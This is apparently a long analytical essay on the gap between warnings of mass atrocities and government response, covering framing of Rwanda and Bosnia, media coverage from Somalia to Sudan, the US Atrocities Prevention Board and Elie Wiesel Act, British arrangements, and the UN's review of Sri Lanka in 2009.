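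The political scientist Alan Kuperman makes the best case that the confusion was honest. He argues that President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about two weeks into the killing, because the war, the loss of the embassy and muddled press reports obscured it. Power replies that Leader knew by eight o'clock on the first morning that killers were going door to door in search of Tutsi. Dallaire's early cables also distinguished the renewed war from what he called ethnic cleansing. Kuperman may be right about the scale, since Leader could report only on Kigali. But his argument does not apply after late April, and on 9 May the Defense Intelligence Agency described an organised genocide alongside the war.

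Officials could have called the violence both genocide and civil war, because the Genocide Convention covers genocide in wartime. But the civil-war frame influenced even people who had no wish to play down the danger. The Pentagon briefing of 11 April treated the violence as a quarrel between two sides, and its forecast depended on whether "both sides can be convinced to return to the peace process", although its author had a clearer idea than most of how many people might die.

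### "Ancient hatreds" in Bosnia

Bosnia's war began in 1992, when the country left Yugoslavia and Serb forces, backed by Belgrade, seized much of its territory. Western leaders often blamed the war on old hatreds. In March 1993, Christopher said that the hatred between Bosnia's Muslims, Serbs and Croats was centuries old and called it "a problem from hell". That June, the British prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that Soviet power had kept Yugoslavia's "ancient hatreds" in check. In a 1994 speech that Democracy Now! has rebroadcast, Clinton spoke of a "cauldron of long-simmering hatreds" when describing the world's conflicts in general, including Rwanda's.

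Ancient hatred is a poor explanation for the war in Bosnia. Bosnia's communities had fought savagely in the Second World War, but they had also lived together peacefully for long periods and intermarried, particularly in the towns. A constant hatred cannot explain why war came in 1992 and not in 1962. The explanation also implies that all sides share the blame and that no policy can remove the cause, so outsiders can only deliver food and wait for the parties to tire. This draws attention away from what outsiders could influence. The ICJ found that Serbia could have greatly constrained the Bosnian Serbs by withdrawing its military and financial support.

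Western policy changed in 1995, when NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces for more than two weeks after the fall of Srebrenica and a deadly attack on a Sarajevo market. The parties agreed to peace at Dayton, Ohio, in November. Croatian and Bosnian government offensives had weakened the Serbs, and the humiliation at Srebrenica had made the old policy hard to sustain. Nobody thought that hatred among Bosnians had faded. In May 1999, with NATO at war over Kosovo, Clinton said he regretted having blamed Balkan conflicts on centuries-old animosities. This suggests that the ancient-hatred frame mostly followed policy, since leaders gave it up when they no longer needed it.

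### Autesserre's study of Congo

The most detailed study of how a frame can misdirect people is Séverine Autesserre's work on the Democratic Republic of Congo, published as an article, *Hobbes and the Congo* (2009), and a book, *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010). Autesserre, a political scientist, asked why foreign peacebuilders did so little about local conflicts between 2003 and 2006, while Congo was moving from war to an elected government. She did more than 330 interviews, studied documents, and spent long periods observing diplomats, UN staff and aid workers in several places.

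Fighting continued in eastern Congo after the national peace deal. Autesserre traces much of it to local disputes over land, resources and power, which national and foreign armed groups used for their own ends. She found that the foreigners working there nevertheless shared four beliefs:

- Congo was now a "post-conflict" country.
- Violence was innate there, so it could be expected even in peacetime.
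- International organisations should deal with national and regional politics, not with quarrels between villages.
- Elections were the proper way to build a state and make peace.

People who held these beliefs had no reason to see land disputes as their responsibility. They focused on the 2006 elections and left most local peacemaking to a few non-governmental organisations.

Autesserre also argues that money, interests and respect for sovereignty are not enough to explain the neglect, since the same governments paid for a very expensive election and intervened freely in Congo's national politics. Diplomats, soldiers and aid workers also had different interests, so it is unlikely that each group independently found the same description convenient. The district of Ituri was an exception. After massacres there in 2003 raised fears of genocide, the European Union sent a French-led force and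 the UN took up the local conflict.

Her evidence comes from one country and doesn't show that more local mediation would have worked. It is even more limited as an explanation of the warning-response gap, because she studied people who had already committed themselves to Congo. How they framed the violence determined what they did with their time and money, but that doesn't show that framing kept anyone away from Rwanda.

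### Telling a cause from an excuse

A better description of the violence should change policy if the frame causes inaction, but not if leaders are using the frame as an excuse, because they will find another excuse or remain inactive without one. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish these cases.

One way to tell whether a label misled people or gave them an excuse is to compare their private and public language. People misled by a label also use it among themselves, whereas people making excuses write one thing in secret papers and tell reporters another. By this test, avoiding "genocide" was an excuse, since American analysts and lawyers used the word freely for weeks before spokesmen could. "Civil war" looks more like a real influence, because Steinberg's memo and the Pentagon briefing of 11 April were both internal.

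American officials already distrusted UN peacekeeping in September 1993, according to History News Network's *Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation*, and they sought UNAMIR's withdrawal on 15 April 1994. The internal debate about the word "genocide" began only in the last week of April, too late to have caused the distrust or the push for withdrawal. The view of the conflict as a civil war dated back to the Arusha talks, so it could have influenced the decision to withdraw.

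The Security Council authorised 5,500 troops on 17 May, with a mandate to protect civilians, while American spokesmen were still avoiding the word "genocide". Christopher accepted the word on 10 June, but the troops came no faster. The full force was not in place until September, two months after the RPF had taken Kigali.

Finally, researchers can compare people who had different interests but saw the same conflict. Autesserre's case is strong because her diplomats and aid workers agreed despite their different interests. Governments disagreed about Rwanda. Kovanda, who had lost much of his father's family in the Holocaust, recognised a genocide and wanted to say so. A government that had been reading the word "genocide" in its own intelligence reports asked his superiors to restrain him.

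Avoiding the word "genocide" therefore probably did little in Washington except make an existing policy easier to defend. Calling the violence a civil war did more harm, chiefly in April, when it led officials who wanted to help, such as Steinberg, to focus on seeking a ceasefire. Officials who wanted the peacekeepers out did not need the civil-war label to argue for withdrawal.

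## Media coverage and pressure to intervene

Many people think governments would act on more warnings if the news media made the public care. In the 1990s this idea became known as the "CNN effect", after the American 24-hour live news channel. The term covers several claims. *Clarifying the CNN Effect* (Livingston, 1997) separates three, and the encyclopedia entry *Television: The CNN Effect* (American Foreign Relations) adds the most controversial one, that coverage can force a government to act.

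- Coverage sets the agenda by moving a crisis from mid-level officials to ministers. James Baker, a former secretary of state, complained that television had made the Balkans a crisis but not Rwanda.
- Coverage forces a decision when pictures push a government into an intervention it would otherwise have avoided. The American diplomat George Kennan explained the landing of American troops in Somalia in December 1992 this way.
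- Coverage speeds up a decision because officials want to announce something before the next bulletin. A White House lawyer called this "foreign policy on deadline".
- Coverage blocks an operation when pictures of casualties turn the public against it.

Media coverage would counter inaction in the first two cases but make it more likely in the last. The usual example of a blocked operation is also from Somalia. In October 1993, television showed a crowd dragging a dead American soldier through Mogadishu, and President Clinton soon decided to withdraw. But 18 Americans had died in the battle, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the deaths.

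### Tests in Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo

In Somalia, the media "followed the troops", as Steven Livingston puts it, although the case was supposed to be the clearest example of television forcing an intervention. Livingston and Todd Eachus counted the stories on CNN and the American networks from July to December 1992 and compared them with the dates of official actions. CNN had shown almost nothing about Somalia before the White House announced a food airlift on 14 August. American coverage then rose fivefold almost overnight, and it rose again after President George H. W. Bush decided to send troops.

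Officials in the government's disaster-relief office, with allies in Congress, had used the media to get the attention of senior people in the White House. Journalists didn't start this campaign, but they may have helped one group of officials persuade another.

Robinson (2000), in *The News Media and Intervention*, looked more closely at Bush's decision on 25 November to send 28,000 troops to Somalia. In the three weeks before the decision, CBS spent three and a half minutes of its evening news on Somalia, and The Washington Post and The New York Times together averaged less than one article a day. In the two weeks after it, CBS broadcast more than two hours of coverage, and the two papers together averaged nine articles a day. The earlier coverage was too sparse to have forced Bush to send troops.

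Robinson thinks coverage can change policy when the government has no settled policy or is divided over it. The coverage must also stay prominent for several days, be sympathetic to the victims and be critical of the government for doing too little. He tested this on two crises with heavy coverage.

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a "safe area". Over the following week the two newspapers ran eight articles a day, many of them scathing about Western policy. Meanwhile, officials in Washington were arguing over whether to defend another safe area, Goražde, and on 23 July the United States threatened air strikes to protect it. Robinson compared this sequence with other accounts of the decision and concluded that coverage had probably been a key factor.

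In Kosovo in 1999, Serb forces drove out much of the Albanian population while NATO bombed Serbia. The two newspapers published more than 1,000 articles in eight weeks, and in April their coverage was mostly critical of a war fought only from the air. Clinton had decided against a ground invasion and did not change his mind. Robinson concludes that coverage has little effect on a government that is sure of its policy. He also thinks coverage can trigger the use of air power but not ground troops.

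His conclusion about ground troops is the weaker of the two. Kosovo is his only case in which heavy coverage favoured sending them, and Clinton had already ruled them out, so either the type of force or the firmness of the policy could explain the result. Certainty is also hard to measure, since any government that resists pressure looks certain afterwards. Even at Goražde, the usual explanation is that Washington wanted to save the UN mission from collapse. But later research has not found a stronger effect. E-International Relations' *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics* summarises that research as showing that coverage is less likely to influence armed intervention than any other response.

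### Coverage of Rwanda

Foreign journalists paid little attention to Rwanda and Burundi before April 1994. The American broadcast networks ignored the killing of about 50,000 people in Burundi in 1993, and no British newspaper sent a staff reporter.

In *The Media and the Rwanda Genocide* (Thompson, 2007), a collection of essays, Richard Dowden recalls passing through Kigali in January 1994 as Africa editor of the British newspaper The Independent. Philippe Gaillard of the Red Cross told him that the government was arming militias and that there were plans for mass killings of Tutsi across the country. Dowden considered writing a story headed "Genocide looms in Rwanda" but decided against it because he had only one source, everyone else he met was hopeful about the peace agreement, and he feared that the article might provoke killing.

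The journalist Linda Melvern writes in the same book that there were never more than 15 reporters in Rwanda at one time after the killing began. In early May, South Africa had 2,500 accredited journalists for its first democratic election. The O. J. Simpson case overtook every other story on the American networks' evening news that summer. America's *Media Camouflage* notes that Newsweek's 18 April issue gave three pages to the suicide of the singer Kurt Cobain and one to Rwanda.

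Newspapers did cover the genocide. Hirji, in *Between Victims and Perpetrators*, found that The New York Times covered Rwanda almost every day, often with several articles. The larger problem was that newspapers printed misleading reports alongside accurate ones, as the table shows. Most of the table's examples come from the chapters by Melvern, Dowden and Alan Kuperman in Thompson's collection.

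| April 1994 | Closer to the truth | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | Libération writes of a genocide of the Tutsi; Le Monde reports that most victims in Kigali are Tutsi | The New York Times reports that the violence seems to be slackening; Le Monde reports less intense fighting |
| 13–16 | The Times describes killings by trained militias; first reports of a large massacre outside Kigali | Le Monde finds a "strange calm" in central Kigali; The Guardian estimates 20,000 dead |
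| 18–24 | A New York Times editorial refers to "what looks very much like genocide" | Le Monde stops its coverage for four days and The Guardian for seven; The Washington Post suggests that few Tutsi have fled because the borders are sealed |
| 25 | The New York Times reports methodical killing of Tutsi across the countryside | |

Kuperman thinks the press mistook the genocide for a civil war, reported that the violence was fading as it grew, and greatly undercounted the dead. It also concentrated on Kigali, which had only 4 per cent of the population. He estimates that about 250,000 Tutsi were dead before the press reported a nationwide campaign. He acknowledges that the situation was confusing and that most foreign reporters had left during the evacuations.

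### Why coverage did not force action in Rwanda

Better coverage would probably not have brought American troops to Rwanda, because officials in Washington had their own intelligence about the genocide by late April and firmly opposed intervening. Livingston adds, in his chapter of Thompson's book, that the Clinton administration believed television had pushed the United States into Somalia and was determined not to let that happen again. If his research on Somalia is right, the administration overestimated television's influence.

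The coverage also created little pressure to intervene. The New York Times editorial of 23 April recognised a probable genocide but concluded that, without a rapid-reaction force, the world could only "stand aside and hope for the best". This is far from the sustained criticism Robinson thinks is needed.

Coverage had a better chance of influencing the decision about the peacekeepers already in Rwanda. Washington demanded a complete withdrawal in mid-April but dropped the demand within a day, so its policy was briefly unsettled, and leaving the existing troops in place would have required far less than sending new ones. But by the time the Security Council voted on 21 April, most reporters had left and two of Europe's leading newspapers had paused their coverage. More critical reporting that week might have kept more peacekeepers there than the 270 who stayed, though nobody can show that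 it would have.

Poor reporting also left some governments short of information. Britain had no embassy in Rwanda, and Dowden writes that the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, depended mainly on what his staff had seen on CNN. Dowden thinks that if governments had recognised the genocide sooner, they might have stopped treating the two armies as equal parties to a civil war. Allan Thompson, who edited the collection, went further, telling the American broadcaster VOA that the media's "virtual absence" contributed to events. The argument is more plausible for Britain than for the United States.

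Vivid pictures of the massacres in Rwanda did not change British policy. Gowing (1997), in *Media Coverage*, recalls that Hurd told a banquet he could barely bring himself to watch the reports, yet his government made no move to stop the killing.

Television crews arrived in large numbers in July, when hundreds of thousands of Hutu, including many of the killers, fled to Goma in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) and cholera broke out. Most of CNN's stories on the whole crisis were about these refugees. The United States then sent soldiers to help with relief work such as delivering water, which was much less risky than fighting the militias. Gowing thinks emotional coverage usually leads to this kind of response, because a relief operation lets a government appear to act without committing itself to ending the violence.

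### Why coverage comes too late for prevention

Prevention has to begin before large-scale killing, but editors want events they can show. Jakobsen (2000), in *Focus on the CNN Effect Misses the Point*, argues that the media pay almost no attention to conflicts before or after the violence, and cover only a few while the fighting lasts. He thinks funding follows coverage, so heavy coverage in the 1990s moved money from long-term prevention into emergency relief. In his view, this indirect effect is far greater than any effect coverage has on decisions to intervene.

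Better journalists would not solve the problem. Dowden was in the right city three months early, spoke to a well-informed source and had good professional reasons not to publish. A forecast of genocide is hard to confirm, and if outsiders prevent the killing there is nothing to film. At a discussion described in Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011), Piers Robinson said that nobody should rely on journalists for early warning, because what is happening will always displace what might happen. Danger and the cost of insurance also keep reporters away from the places where warnings are most needed.

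### Satellite images and fighters' videos from Sudan

A lack of pictures was part of the reason there was little pressure to intervene in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The cameraman Nick Hughes took some of the only known footage of the killings. When the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured El Fasher, Sudan, in October 2025, foreign reporters couldn't reach the city, but outsiders could see evidence of a massacre in satellite photographs of blood on the ground and in videos that fighters posted of their own crimes.

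The pictures did bring attention. Middle East Eye's opinion piece *Why international media suddenly cares about Sudan* describes a rush of reports and analysis once the evidence had become impossible to ignore. It praises some of this coverage but complains that "it was too late". The new technology had made the killing visible from a distance, but editors still waited for it to happen before they increased their coverage.

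They had paid much less attention to Sudan during the previous two and a half years of war. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) reports that in the year to September 2024, The New York Times ran almost ten times as many articles featuring Gaza as Sudan, and over 13 times as many about Ukraine. Jewish News' *The world was outraged by Gaza* cites a London School of Economics study which found that British outlets published 18 times as many stories about Gaza as about Sudan in the nine months after 7 October 2023.

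The 2025 Global Peace Index provides a broader count. Vision of Humanity's *Sudan's renewed genocide warnings* gives the median number of articles per death as 1,663 in high-income countries and 17.4 in low-income ones. Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don't make headlines* explains that the count covers civilian deaths in conflict. The gap is partly due to how few such deaths some rich countries have, since a country with only a handful can easily have thousands of articles for each.

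El Fasher drew attention to Sudan, but by January 2026 Dabanga's *Explosive international events are reshaping priorities* described how Venezuela, Iran and other crises were drawing it away again.

There are also more pictures to check and fewer people to check them. Hamilton, in *Atrocity Prevention in the New Media Landscape*, notes that news organisations have closed foreign bureaus while people in war zones have begun publishing their own accounts. Nieman Reports' *Sudan's Journalists Risk Everything to Cover a War the World Ignores* reports that more than 30 journalists have been killed in Sudan since 2023. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, finds that propaganda from both armies and the lack of reporting from the field make it hard to tell real information from false. A minister who would rather not act can therefore call a video unverified. In the 1990s, Gowing had already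 noticed governments using doubts about press reports as an excuse not to act.

### How publicity can help

Publicity is most likely to help when a government is undecided about taking a limited step. People who want to prevent a massacre should therefore ask for something specific, such as keeping peacekeepers in place, while officials are still debating it. A general demand to "do something" is more likely to produce a relief operation.

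Coverage that comes too late to protect one town may still help protect another. The reports from Srebrenica could not save the people there, but they may have helped to protect Goražde. UN investigators used the same reasoning in 2026 when they warned that El Obeid must not suffer the same fate as El Fasher. The opportunity to act on such coverage may last only a few weeks before another crisis dominates the news.

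Journalists can also influence officials without arousing the public. Christoph Meyer's research team on the Foresight project spent three years studying warnings about conflicts including Rwanda, Darfur and Georgia. According to Duck of Minerva, they found that decision-makers are as likely to respond to a journalist or NGO they trust as to their own intelligence agencies. A correspondent who knows a country well may therefore do more good by convincing one minister than by reaching a large audience. Such influence depends on news organisations paying for correspondents in places where nothing dramatic has happened yet.

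Campaigns for media attention can also do harm. Kuperman argues that after Rwanda, rebels and human rights groups learned to allege genocide to attract intervention, and that reporters passed on claims they couldn't confirm. He cites East Timor in 1999, where the press reported genocide but the UN later estimated about 1,000 deaths. Such exaggeration gives officials a reason to doubt the next warning. Jakobsen's point about money is harder to answer, because even an accurate campaign that draws coverage to one war may divert funds from countries where there is still time for prevention.

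## Giving one body responsibility for atrocity prevention

Even a well-informed and sympathetic official may not act on a warning if preventing atrocities is nobody's job in particular. In January 1994 the UN's peacekeeping department had answered Dallaire's cable, Boutros-Ghali's office had it on file, and three embassies in Kigali had heard its main points. When Habyarimana did not report back on the militias, nobody in New York was obliged to pursue the matter.

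One remedy is to give warnings an owner, a named person or body that must see that each serious warning gets a decision. An owner has to pass three tests:

- **Duty:** it must take up serious warnings, and others can hold it to account if it doesn't.
- **Authority:** it can demand answers from other offices and put a question to the people able to decide it.
- **Resources:** it has enough staff, intelligence and money to examine a warning and begin a response.

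The body responsible for atrocity prevention does not have to favour intervention. It has done its job if the right people consider the warning and decide, for stated reasons, to do nothing.

When no single body is responsible for the response, a warning of mass killing usually goes to several offices that each handle part of the problem. In the American government, a regional bureau manages relations with the country concerned, human rights officials know the subject but don't control the policy, aid officials have money for projects, and intelligence analysts assess the danger but leave the response to others. Each office can do its own work properly while assuming that another will propose a response. Sending the warning to more offices can make this worse, because each then has more reason to wait for another to act.

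### The Atrocities Prevention Board

The American effort to give one body responsibility for atrocity prevention began outside government. Madeleine Albright, who as UN ambassador in April 1994 had got Washington to change its instructions on withdrawing UN peacekeepers from Rwanda, chaired a Genocide Prevention Task Force with William Cohen, a former defence secretary. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, one of the task force's three conveners, private foundations paid for the work and the report was published in December 2008.

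The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Genocide Prevention Task Force* summarises the report's 34 recommendations, which begin with high-level attention and standing institutions. The main institution proposed was an Atrocities Prevention Committee at the National Security Council, which would analyse threats and consider preventive action. Common Dreams' *Bipartisan US Panel Offers Blueprint to Prevent Genocide* (2008) adds that the intelligence agencies would have to cover possible genocides in their annual report on threats.

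President Obama adopted much of this in a directive of 4 August 2011, which ordered officials to set up an Atrocities Prevention Board within 120 days. The Board first met on 23 April 2012 under Samantha Power, a White House official who, as a journalist, had criticised American inaction in Rwanda. According to a White House fact sheet issued that day, its members came from the State, Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the Joint Staff, the aid agency USAID, the mission to the UN, the intelligence agencies and the vice-president's office. Agency heads had chosen them by name, and all were assistant secretaries or more senior.

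The Board was to meet at least monthly, and at short notice in an emergency. Intelligence agencies briefed it on countries at risk, and a group of more junior officials prepared its cases. It could ask agencies for analysis, press them to send staff or find small sums of money, and pass recommendations to the Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-ranking officials of the main departments. It could not order sanctions or deploy troops, and other White House committees still controlled policy towards each country.

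The Board therefore had a clear duty, some authority and few resources of its own. It was also slow to reach senior officials. The deputies were to review its work at least twice a year, and cabinet members at least once a year. By comparison, the killing in Rwanda took about 100 days. Emergency meetings could bring officials together sooner, but only if a senior official agreed that there was an emergency.

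### What insiders thought of it

James Finkel, a longtime official who helped develop the Board, assessed its first two years in *Atrocity Prevention at the Crossroads* (2014). Stephen Pomper, who later ran its work at the White House, looked back on the whole period in *Atrocity Prevention Under the Obama Administration* (2018). They give the Board some credit in cases including Burundi and the Central African Republic, while Syria and South Sudan show its limits.

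Burundi is the more encouraging case. The Board had been watching the country before April 2015, when President Pierre Nkurunziza announced that he would seek a third term and protests broke out in the capital. Hundreds of people died over the following months, and more than 200,000 fled the country, but the ethnic mass killing that many had feared did not follow. It is hard to say how much the Board contributed, because African governments and the UN were also trying to calm the crisis, and most countries at high risk of mass killing escape it anyway.

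The United States closed its embassy in the Central African Republic in December 2012, and rebels took the capital in March 2013. Washington did not start paying on a large scale to transport and equip African peacekeepers until late that year, when militias were already killing civilians. The Board may have helped to get money and attention for a country that few senior American officials were following, but both came too late for prevention.

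Syria had been at war for a year when the Board first met, and the president and his cabinet were making the important decisions themselves. As a committee of assistant secretaries, the Board could help document crimes, but it could not decide whether to arm the rebels or bomb the government's forces. In South Sudan, where civil war began in December 2013, American officials had close ties to the new country's leaders and disagreed for years about an arms embargo. When the United States finally put an embargo to a vote in the Security Council, in December 2016, the resolution got seven votes, two short of the nine it needed.

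The four cases suggest that the Board was most useful where senior officials had no firm policy, much as Robinson found with media coverage. That achievement is modest but still matters, because most countries at risk never get a president's attention.

### The Elie Wiesel Act

Obama strengthened the Board with an executive order in 2016, but a later president could revoke the order. Congress tried to make the work permanent through the *Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act of 2018*, which President Trump signed in January 2019. Kaufman (2020), in *Legislating Atrocity Prevention*, counted it among new American laws with "great potential" to help address atrocities.

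A president can abolish the Board without breaking the law, because the Act mentions it in a "sense of Congress", a passage that expresses an opinion and binds nobody. In it, Congress calls coordination through such a body "critically important" and says that officials *should* meet regularly and make resources available. Many accounts overstate what the Act requires. For example, Kim Hart and Wes Rist, two former officials who worked on atrocity prevention, write in The Hill's *Trump is undermining his own law that prevents mass atrocities* that it mandates a coordinating body.

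The Act does create two firm duties. The State Department must train diplomats to recognise warning signs before it posts them to countries at risk, and the president must send Congress a report every year. The report has to cover current atrocities, the countries where more are likely, the money spent on prevention and what happened to the previous year's recommendations. Under a 2021 amendment, it must also describe what agencies have done to prevent atrocities in countries at risk, with particular attention to the 30 that the State Department considers most likely to suffer a new mass killing.

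A member of Congress could compare the report's list of dangers with its list of actions and ask about any country that appears only on the first. But Congress set no penalty for a late or empty report, so enforcement depends on its willingness to complain.

### From a board to a task force

Later in 2019 the Trump administration replaced the Board with an Atrocity Early Warning Task Force. *What the White House and Congress Can Do* (D'Alessandra 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the White House led the task force and the State Department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations provided its secretariat. According to the paper, members drew on two government risk assessments, one of them secret, and on the Early Warning Project's public rankings.

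The task force had much the same duty as the Board but less authority, because it met below the assistant secretary level. Atrocity prevention also had little funding. The administration reported $10.5 million for programmes worldwide from the 2019 budgets of USAID and the State Department. Divided equally among 30 countries, that would be $350,000 each.

The administration's strongest efforts concerned Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained and persecuted Uyghurs and other minorities. It raised the issue repeatedly at the UN, imposed sanctions and export controls, and in January 2021 declared that China was committing genocide. D'Alessandra notes complaints that this focus overshadowed other crises. Trump's secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, took a personal interest in Xinjiang, so the case is better evidence of what the government could do when a senior official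 championed an issue than of what the task force could do.

Outside groups disagreed about the task force's record. D'Alessandra quotes a civil society assessment that credited the administration with "valuable and constructive contributions". But the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL, 2020), a Quaker lobby group, complained of the "shocking brevity" of the 2020 report to Congress and argued that the Act could not work unless senior leaders made prevention a priority. The following year the Prevention and Protection Working Group, a coalition that FCNL convenes, urged Congress to check that agencies were hiring the staff they needed and spending the money they had been given.

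The U.S. State Department's *2022 Report to Congress* (2022) records that the Biden administration published the first American strategy for preventing atrocities in July 2022. The task force then picked pilot countries for early work and expanded training for diplomats. FCNL (2024) lists some efforts that successive administrations reported to Congress, including early warning in Yemen, investigations in Ethiopia and mediation in South Sudan. These are activities rather than results, and all three countries had already suffered mass violence.

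### What the 2025 reorganisation removed

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation of the State Department that abolished the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations. The bureau had served as the task force's secretariat and had been carrying out the Elie Wiesel Act for the department. A spokeswoman called the department "bloated" and unable to do its basic work. Anne Witkowsky, who had run the bureau under Biden, told Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, that the rest of the department had been making heavy use of the bureau's work, and that she considered this efficient.

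The department also closed the Office of Global Criminal Justice, which had led the process of deciding whether to call atrocities genocide. In a letter to Rubio that September, Rep. McGovern and two other members of Congress noted that the office's legal duties had gone to the department's lawyers and asked who would take over its other work, such as contact with survivors and support for investigations in Syria and Myanmar (Office of Rep. McGovern, 2025).

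Other parts of the system disappeared at about the same time. The administration dismantled USAID, which had paid for much of the prevention work abroad, and D'Alessandra reports that it disbanded the group that supplied intelligence on atrocities. According to Hart and Rist, nearly all the government's specialists were dismissed, reassigned, retired or put on leave. Hart and Rist had both lost their own government jobs that April, so they are not neutral, but the closures they describe are documented.

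The 2025 report to Congress was due in mid-July and did not arrive. At least ten former officials wrote a "shadow report" in its place, and Rist (2025) circulated it on 25 July. In September the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body, confirmed that the administration had missed the deadline. The commission also asked the State Department to clarify who was now responsible for preventing atrocities, according to Baptist Standard's *Report links mass atrocities to religious freedom violations*.

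Congress extended the reporting duty by six years in April 2024, so another report was due in 2026. It is unclear whether the administration filed it, or sent the 2025 report late. The latest report known to be public is the U.S. State Department's *2024 Elie Wiesel Act Report to Congress* (2024). It is also unclear whether the task force has met since the reorganisation. Even if it still formally exists, it would fail the test of resources because its secretariat is closed and most of its specialists are gone.

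### Britain without an owner

Britain has never had a body like the Board. In October 2026 the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes, made up of lawyers, policy advisers and parliamentarians from several parties, published *The Atrocity Crimes Review*, a study of Britain's arrangements for preventing atrocities. The group had invited written evidence and held three hearings in Parliament. It found no comprehensive strategy, no minister with dedicated responsibility, no clearly identified budget, and no reliable way of turning early warnings into action. It blamed successive governments, including the one in office when El Fasher fell.

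The group campaigns for reform, so it had reason to stress what was missing. But it is easy to check whether a government has a strategy, a lead minister or a budget line, and a government that had them could point to them.

D'Alessandra co-wrote the review, and its proposals resemble those she made for the United States. The table sorts both sets by the three tests.

| Test | Proposed for the United States | Proposed for Britain |
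|---|---|---|
| Duty | Congress makes the task force meet at least twice a year and holds regular hearings | A named minister is responsible, and the government reports to Parliament |
| Authority | Members are assistant secretaries or above; a senior White House official leads; each regional bureau has an adviser | The minister coordinates the whole of government; an independent expert body, set up by law, assesses risks |
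| Resources | Congress provides money for all 30 countries most at risk | A strategy with transparent funding |

The independent expert body is the most interesting difference. Officials who would have to pay for a response have a reason to play down the danger. Outside experts would make that harder by reporting to Parliament as well as to ministers, but they could not make a minister act.

### Whether an owner only isolates the issue

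Creating a special body can backfire if its leaders are too junior. Regional officials may start to treat atrocities as the specialists' business, and ministers can cite the body's existence as proof that they take prevention seriously. The specialists' warnings then circulate among themselves without reaching the people who make decisions. Washington's Africa officials were in a roughly similar position in 1994, when Richard Clarke's peacekeeping staff had more say than they did over UNAMIR. The UN's special adviser on genocide prevention, a post created in 2004, also has a duty to warn but no power to decide how to respond.

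The American record supports this objection when a response would require a major commitment. The Board did not change the main decisions on Syria, and FCNL complained of a lack of senior interest less than two years after the Act became law. Hart and Rist argue that prevention must be built into government so that it can compete with other legitimate goals. But the institutions they had worked in could not protect themselves once the leadership became hostile.

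The objection is weaker for cheap, early measures, such as an extra political officer or a mediation project. A country's place among the 30 most at risk is enough to justify either one, and neither usually needs a president's approval. For most of these countries, if a mid-level body isn't responsible for prevention, no one will be.

For more demanding responses, the responsible body needs a way to bypass officials who disagree with it. It could have the right to bring a disputed warning to cabinet members within, say, two weeks, and to receive a written answer. In January 2004, such a right would have forced Washington to decide openly whether the Naivasha talks were worth keeping Darfur off the Security Council's agenda. Cabinet members might well have made the same choice, but they would have had to acknowledge it. Placing advisers in the regional bureaux, as D'Alessandra suggests, would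 also help stop other officials from leaving atrocity prevention to specialists.

Writing these arrangements into law would make them harder to abolish, though by less than reformers may hope. Congress had also required the annual report by law and given USAID its own legal mandate.

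## What the UN's reviews of Sri Lanka and Myanmar found

Like the American and British governments, the UN has struggled to decide who should respond to a warning. It has twice reviewed its own conduct after mass killings in countries where it had aid and development staff but no peacekeepers. The first review covered the end of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009 and led to a reform called Human Rights Up Front. The second covered the Myanmar army's expulsion of the Rohingya, which began less than four years after the UN launched that reform.

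### The last months of the war in Sri Lanka

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, had fought since the late 1970s for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. By September 2008 the army was closing in on the Wanni, the last area the LTTE held. The government told the UN that it could no longer guarantee the safety of staff there. Within three weeks the UN had withdrawn its international staff, although the Red Cross stayed. Residents had pleaded with the UN staff to stay, partly so that someone would witness what happened.

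From January 2009 the army shelled the Wanni heavily, including the "no-fire zones" where it had told civilians to go. The LTTE fired from among civilians and shot people who tried to escape. In January, shelling trapped the UN's eleventh food convoy for two weeks, and the UN sent no more convoys by road. The government declared victory on 19 May.

Nobody knows how many civilians died. A UN panel of experts reported in 2011 that credible sources put the number as high as 40,000, while some government sources put it well below 10,000. Much higher figures come from comparing population counts. Local officials counted 429,059 people in the Wanni in autumn 2008, and aid agencies had registered 282,380 people from there by July 2009, which leaves 146,679 unaccounted for. This difference is not a death toll, because the LTTE had reasons to inflate the population and some people may have left without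 registering. But the government's own population figures were less reliable, since it insisted during the fighting that only about 70,000 people were in the Wanni and then interned almost 280,000 who came out.

### What the UN counted and what it published

In 2012 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked a small panel led by Charles Petrie to examine the UN's conduct. The panel reviewed about 7,000 documents, and the UN published the panel's findings that November as the *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel* (2012). The published copy had passages blacked out, which TamilNet, a Tamil news website, later printed in *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie's Report* (2015).

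The UN had no system for recording civilian deaths when two staff members returned from the trapped convoy in late January with first-hand evidence of shelling. A few of their colleagues in Colombo, the capital, began counting casualties on their own initiative. They included a death or injury only if three independent sources confirmed it, and they documented 2,683 deaths and 7,241 injuries between 20 January and 2 March. According to their records, government fire caused a large majority of these casualties.

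Senior officials passed on parts of this. On 7 February the resident coordinator, the UN's top official in the country, wrote to the foreign minister that more than 1,000 civilians had died in just over two weeks. He credited the government with making its "best efforts" to avoid this and said the UN would not publish the details. On 27 February the UN's humanitarian chief told the Security Council that at least "dozens of people per day" were dying. This was accurate, as the staff's count works out at about 64 a day. But he gave no total and did not say who was firing most of the shells. Diplomats in Colombo received the totals on 9 March, with a frank account of the LTTE's crimes but not of the government's responsibility for the shelling.

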